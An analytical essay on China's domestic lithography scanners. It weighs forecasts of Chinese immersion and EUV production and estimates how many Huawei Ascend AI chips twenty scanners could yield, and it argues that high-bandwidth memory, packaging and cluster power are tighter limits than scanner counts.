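The immersion question has no minimum process node or number of machines, so one scanner printing 28 nm chips at Hua Hong in late 2027 could be enough, even if AI Futures Project is right that 7 nm production at scale is years away. For the second question, a fab could use scanners made anywhere, so imported EUV scanners would count if export controls were relaxed. Yet 90% still looks far too high, since no government seems close to allowing such exports and the June forecast puts Chinese EUV scanners in volume no earlier than 2037.

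Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) gives June 2027 as the date for a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which a single prototype might satisfy. The forecast was also not very stable, since its median moved from November 2027 in August, with 27 forecasters, to June 2027 in September, with 28. Reuters reported that the Shenzhen project aims to produce working chips by 2028, but that date is also for a prototype, so it is not comparable with forecasts of volume production.

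RAND, an American research institute, tried to make its forecasting questions more precise by setting minimum speeds. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV ArFi photolithography machines* set a minimum of 140 wafers an hour for an immersion machine produced before 2026. ASML's XT:1950i, at 148 wafers an hour, would have qualified, although it came years before ASML had a scanner suited to 7 nm. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's scanner when the deadline arrived, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it qualified because its throughput hadn't been published. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) set a minimum of 90 wafers an hour for an EUV machine produced before 2030, less than half the speed of ASML's current low-NA machine.

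CSET's 2021 survey asked when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. A Chinese company could supply every fab in the country without meeting that standard if nobody abroad wanted its machines. China could therefore reach the June milestones long before CSET's, or without ever reaching CSET's.

None of these forecast questions does all three things needed to make it relevant to AI: name the process, require machines built in China, and set a number of wafers per month.

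### Did the July reports refute the June forecast?

News of Aishengna's production on 27 July cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) compared the news with the June forecast and suggested that analysts had dismissed China too soon. The headline misstates the forecast, which gave 2032 as its earliest date and said only that a date in the 2020s would need strong justification.

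The reported progress does not meet the June milestone. Aishengna planned about five 28 nm-class machines for 2026, and no fab is known to be making chips with them in volume. ChinaTechNews itself notes that the machines trail ASML's in performance and reliability and may need months of qualification.

If China is producing a better machine than the 2025 prototype, the calculation should start from a later ASML model. The table covers several ASML models that the 2026 machine might match. For each one, it adds the tool gap to 2015, when ASML had a scanner capable of 7 nm, and to 2018, when TSMC was using such scanners in volume.

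| ASML equivalent of the 2026 machine | Tool gap (years) | Counting to 2015 | Counting to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First immersion scanner, 2004 | 22 | 2037 | 2040 |
| Machines of 2007 | 19 | 2034 | 2037 |
| NXT:1950i, shipped 2009 | 17 | 2032 | 2035 |
| A hypothetical machine of 2012 | 14 | 2029 | 2032 |
| NXT:1980Di, 2015 | 11 | 2026 | 2029 |

If the machine matches the NXT:1950i, as press reports suggest, the forecast moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. The shift is only one year because AI Futures Project had already expected China to have such a machine in 2027. If Aishengna has merely put the 2025 design into production, the forecast moves one year later, because China would have spent a year without narrowing the gap. If the machine only matches 2004 technology, as UBS suggests, the forecast would move even later.

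Even on the more generous count, reaching the milestone in the 2020s would take a machine at least as good as ASML's from 2012. Nothing published about Aishengna's scanner suggests it is that good. Overlay figures from a fab, or a large repeat order from SMIC after a year of use, could be evidence that it is. Fabs have political reasons to place first orders, so a repeat order would be more convincing.

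## From a count of scanners to a number of AI chips

In a year, twenty Chinese immersion scanners could print enough processor dies for about 42 million AI chips or for fewer than one million, depending on how well the machines work. The number of machines is only the first term in a chain of calculations:

wafers per year = scanners × wafers exposed per hour × productive hours per year ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

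working chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

computing power = working chips × performance per chip

If a chip contains two processor dies, the second line must also be divided by two and multiplied by the packaging yield (the share of assembled chips that work).

### Twenty scanners making one AI chip

Suppose SMIC gets the 20 Chinese scanners planned for 2027, qualifies them all, and uses them for a full year to make Huawei's Ascend 950, which has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each. In the high case the scanners work as well as ASML's, and in the low case they are slow, often idle and inaccurate.

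| Input | Low case | High case | High case raises output by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 175 | 295 | 1.7× |
| Productive hours per year | 4,400 (assumed) | 7,400 | 1.7× |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 50 (assumed) | 34 | 1.5× |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | – |
| Die yield | 5% (assumed) | 57% | 11× |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% | – |
| Performance per chip, in H100s | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

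The two speeds are Raaijmakers' figures for ASML's old NXT:1950i, which press reports liken to the Chinese scanner, and its much newer NXT:2050i. ASML gives a figure of 6,000 wafers a day for its latest immersion machines. At 295 wafers an hour, that takes a little over 20 hours a day, or about 7,400 hours a year.

The low case assumes that the scanners expose wafers only half the time. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* reported that ASML's early EUV machines were available 70% to 80% of the time, and even an available machine sometimes sits idle for lack of wafers. Under this assumption, each Chinese scanner would make 770,000 exposures a year. ASML (2008) announced that 76 of its machines, all of them dry, had each made more than a million in twelve months, so the low case assumes less output per scanner than some machines had already achieved by 2008.

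The 34 exposures are ASML's count of lithography steps for a 7 nm process without EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The count probably covers only the finer layers, since such a process uses about 87 masks in total and dry scanners can print many of the others. If immersion scanners had to print all 87, the high case would fall from 42 million chips to 16 million.

A common estimate of the number of whole dies on a 300 mm wafer is

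π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

where A is the area of the die in mm². The second term subtracts dies that the edge of the wafer cuts off. For 400 mm² the result is 143.

The high-case yield comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC's 7 nm process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. For a 4 cm² (400 mm²) die, that gives a yield of e^(−0.56), or 57%. Epoch AI uses a more pessimistic example, in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the defect density this implies, only 35% of 400 mm² dies would work. The low case starts from that 35% and assumes that a Chinese scanner's poor alignment ruins 10% of the remaining dies at each of 19 multipatterning masks, which leaves about 5%.

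The packaging yield is Epoch AI's assumption for an earlier Ascend chip. Epoch AI also rates the Ascend 950 at about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip used as a common unit of computing power.

| Result | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 26,000 | 107,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 7 | 82 |
| AI chips per year | 0.9 million | 42 million |
| H100-equivalents per year | 0.4 million | 21 million |
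| Share of Nvidia's estimated 2026 output | 2% | 91% |

Yield affects the chip count far more than any other input. A slow scanner with ASML's accuracy would give about 10 million chips, while a fast one with the low case's accuracy would give fewer than 4 million. The most useful fact about Aishengna's machine would therefore be its overlay accuracy, rather than its speed or the number built.

SMIC would be foolish to run the low case as described, because it would throw away 95% of its dies. If it used the Chinese scanners only for coarse layers and the yield stayed at 35%, the low case would rise sevenfold, to about 6 million chips. However, SMIC may not have enough coarse layers to use all 20 machines fully.

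### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's output

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. The high case of 107,000 wafers a month exceeds even the 2027 figure. SMIC could not reach it within a year just by installing scanners, because it would also need the buildings and every other kind of machine required to make those wafers.

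In the low case, twenty scanners would process 26,000 wafers a month but add few working dies. SMIC could get as many working dies by allocating another 4% to 6% of its estimated 2026 capacity to the Ascend 950.

By the same arithmetic, SMIC would need about 11 immersion scanners to process 60,000 wafers a month at the high case's speed and exposure count, or 36 at a million exposures per scanner per year and 50 per wafer. China has imported an estimated 270 or so immersion scanners since 2021, so most of them must be used for other products. A shortage of scanners in China therefore doesn't explain why SMIC makes so few AI chips, although a shortage of accurate ones might.

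Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. SemiAnalysis estimates 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, up from 507,000 in 2024, and rejects a reported figure of 200,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025, but it relies on SemiAnalysis for several inputs, so the two estimates are not independent. For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. SemiAnalysis had expected fewer than a million unless Huawei obtained more foreign memory.

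The forecasts for individual chips differ too. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to roughly double production of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Epoch AI expects 910C production to fall from more than 600,000 to about 430,000 as Huawei runs out of stockpiled memory.

Epoch AI's total for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. With yields between 35% and 57%, SMIC would need 2,700 to 4,500 wafers a month to make their processor dies, or 5% to 7% of its estimated capacity. Adding the larger dies of the 910C would bring the share to 18% at most. SemiAnalysis likewise found that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. (It also says that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". A wafer holds only about 80 dies of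 the 910C's size, so even a perfect yield would give 1.6 million. It probably meant millions per year.)

If each wafer needs 50 exposures and each immersion scanner makes a million exposures a year, three scanners could print all the Ascend 950 dies that Huawei needs in 2026. If the estimates of SMIC's capacity are right, China already has enough scanners for the processor dies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned that multipatterning at scale could give China enough chips to speed up its AI progress, despite much lower yields.

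SemiAnalysis's estimates of SMIC's capacity and yield may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, competing with Huawei's AI and phone chips for scarce SMIC wafers. Half a million chips with as much silicon as the Ascend 950 would take only about 2,000 wafers a month, even at a 35% yield. If SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month, Cambricon should easily be able to get 2,000. Either phone chips and other products take up most of the capacity, or SMIC's capacity or yield is lower than SemiAnalysis estimates.

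Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JPMorgan estimate that a wafer at SMIC takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Once production is steady, the longer time doesn't reduce the number of wafers that leave the fab each month. But a scanner that started work in January would add no finished chips until about September, and engineers would wait just as long to learn whether a change had improved the finished product.

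Estimates based on SMIC alone will be too low if other Chinese fabs succeed. SemiAnalysis reports that the fabs it believes Huawei owns could together overtake SMIC's production in 2026. Hua Hong could add to this with the processes it licenses from SMIC, an arrangement that STEEL Team and colleagues attribute to government direction.

### Nvidia's wafers

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 to provide as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Most of these chips have two processor dies, each near the largest size a scanner can print. A wafer holds about 65 dies of 800 mm², and 57% of them would work if the defect density were half of SMIC's. Nvidia would then need roughly 27,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's estimated capacity.

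Each of those wafers provides about 72 H100-equivalents. An SMIC wafer of Ascend 950s provides 16 at a 57% yield and 10 at 35%. A TSMC wafer therefore provides four to seven times as much AI computing power, though the processes used for Nvidia's chips are only about twice as dense as N+3. The rest of the difference comes from yield, packaging losses and chip design. A comparison that only multiplied wafers by transistor density would overstate China's output by a factor of two or more.

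### High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit

The calculation so far leaves out high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that uses HBM, needs four stacks per chip, so the high case would need about 168 million stacks a year and the low case 3.5 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that China acquired 13 million stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million from Samsung in the final month. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million in 2026, fewer than even the low case would need.

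Good evidence suggests that memory was already the limit in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips because it lacked the memory for the rest. In trade talks with Washington, Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Governments don't always ask for what they need most, but this request fits the production figures.

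The shortage continued in 2026. In September, Reuters sources cited in *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) said Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping HBM from a supplier it did not name.

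Downing's finding casts some doubt on Epoch AI's forecast that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, would supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascends in 2026. The forecast also assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of each year and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

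Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing a second version of the chip. The 950PR has the same processor dies but uses slower memory that CXMT can already make in quantity. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to account for 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It can move 1.6 terabytes of data per second between processor and memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. That speed suits the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. Writing the answer, one word or part of a word at a time, requires the chip to reread the model's data repeatedly, so slow memory leaves its processors idle.

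Fewer scanners would not necessarily mean fewer Chinese AI chips this year, because processor dies are more plentiful than the memory to go with them. *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls lithography tools "an optimal choke point" for limiting China's computing power. That may be right over a decade, because no other company can replace ASML's machines.

CXMT is a more complicated case because it uses immersion scanners to make memory. Tom's Hardware projects that it will process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and argues that scanners, rather than factory space, limit its growth. But HBM takes up less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers in Epoch AI's model. SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that CXMT had enough wafers for tens of millions of stacks but lacked the equipment to turn ordinary memory lines into HBM lines. More scanners would help CXMT sell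 more memory of every kind, but it would still need other equipment to drill the vertical connections through HBM dies and stack them.

The memory limit should loosen as CXMT expands. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT's HBM capacity rises from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's usable HBM supply would then be 11 times Huawei's domestic supply, down from 73 times. But Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to about 9 times, so with Chinese memory alone Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Measured by memory bandwidth, the figure would be about 3%.

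Huawei could respond by putting more processor silicon beside each gigabyte of memory. It would then need more wafers from SMIC, and scanners could become the limit again.

### Packaging and the other machines

When memory is scarce, the yield of advanced packaging, which joins the processor dies and memory stacks, matters more than die yield. A bad processor die can be discarded before assembly and replaced, but a failed package usually wastes its memory too. If packaging yield rose from 80% to 90%, Huawei could make 12.5% more chips from the same memory. Raising SMIC's die yield from 35% to 57% would save wafers but add no chips until Huawei got more memory.

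China is fairly strong in packaging. Epoch AI cites decades of experience at assembly companies such as JCET and Tongfu, and finds that most of the tools for bonding dies fall outside export controls. But Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, while transistor density is expected to rise by only about 20%. Huawei will have to get most of the gain from bigger dies or more dies per package, which makes each package harder to assemble and each failed package more expensive. Epoch AI does not model packaging capacity separately, and describes its output figures as upper limits because packaging or processor dies could run short before memory.

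A fab can process only as many wafers as its slowest group of machines can handle, so a fab that doubled its scanners but not its etchers might produce no more wafers than before. Multipatterning tightens this limit by adding etching, deposition and measurement steps. An executive at KLA, which makes measuring equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that the growing number of layers was creating much more measurement work.

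Chinese suppliers provided more than 40% of the etching and thin-film deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware. They provided 25% of the metrology (measuring) equipment and 18% of the lithography equipment, mostly for older processes and packaging. AI Futures Project notes that export controls already cover advanced machines for etching, deposition and metrology. Metrology may therefore be the next weak point after lithography. But these percentages only measure who sold the machines, and a fab that already has enough imported metrology tools has no immediate shortage.

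On current evidence, HBM supply limits output of chips like the 950DT more than anything else does. SMIC's wafer supply and yield probably matter more for the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. No comparable figures show that etching, deposition, metrology or packaging is limiting Huawei's output in 2026, but such a shortage would be hard for outsiders to detect while memory is short.

### Why ASML's total is the wrong comparison for AI

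China's planned immersion scanners for 2027 amount to 12% of ASML's, a ratio that compares the toolmakers fairly well but is a poor guide to AI chip output. If each wafer needed 50 immersion exposures, Nvidia's entire 2026 output would occupy only about 16 scanners, each making a million exposures a year. That count excludes EUV scanners, memory, and AI chips from Google and other companies, but ASML sells about eight times as many immersion scanners in a single year.

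Most of the others make memory, phone processors and chips on older processes. ASML sells its fastest immersion scanner, the NXT:1980Fi, for both advanced and mature processes. Some of ASML's machines go to China, where demand comes mainly from mainstream logic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. If Chinese fabs still buy about 45 immersion scanners a year from ASML, that is more than twice as many as Aishengna hopes to build there in 2027.

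Dividing by ASML's total can therefore make a small Chinese programme look less important than it is. Twenty good scanners would be a lot if they were used only for AI chips, but SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are all due to receive some of the Chinese machines, so the Chinese count should also include only the scanners used for AI chips. If a third of the 20 went to AI processors, the high case would fall to 14 million chips and the low case to about 300,000.

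### Larger clusters of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion, so it takes almost seven Ascends to match one B300 on paper. Nvidia connects 72 B300s in a rack, so by the same measure Huawei would need 486 Ascends to match one rack.

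Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, equivalent on paper to about 17 Nvidia racks, but communication between so many chips is difficult. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can send data to any other at full speed, even when all 72 are sending at once. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so data between distant ones has to pass through several shared links that may be congested. Each Ascend chip can send about one terabyte per second into the network, but that figure doesn't measure how much data reaches a chip at the other end.

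Some AI models suit this design better than others. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The messages between chips are frequent but small, which makes narrow links less of a problem. Good software could keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that these systems make up for the weaker hardware.

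Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Chinese AI companies now have strong reasons to help fix such problems, so this disadvantage could shrink faster than the one in manufacturing.

Matching one B300 takes 6.75 Ascends, so an Ascend would have to draw less than 15% of a B300's power for the two systems to be equally efficient. Half is a more reasonable guess, because the Ascend has about half as much processor silicon, made on a process that is inefficient by current standards. A Chinese data centre would then need about 3.4 times as much power as an Nvidia one for the same rated performance. The optical links and extra switches would add to this.

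A 100-megawatt data centre can power 50,000 B300s, assuming two kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment. An equivalent data centre using Ascend chips would need about 340 megawatts. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, the additional electricity would cost about $125 million a year. A government or a large company could afford this if the power were available.

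The chips would cost far more. The B300s would cost about $2 billion at Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 each. The Chinese data centre would need 337,500 Ascend 950DTs, which would cost more than $12 billion at the September price that China Economic Review reported. That number of chips is also slightly more than the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, even with smuggled memory.
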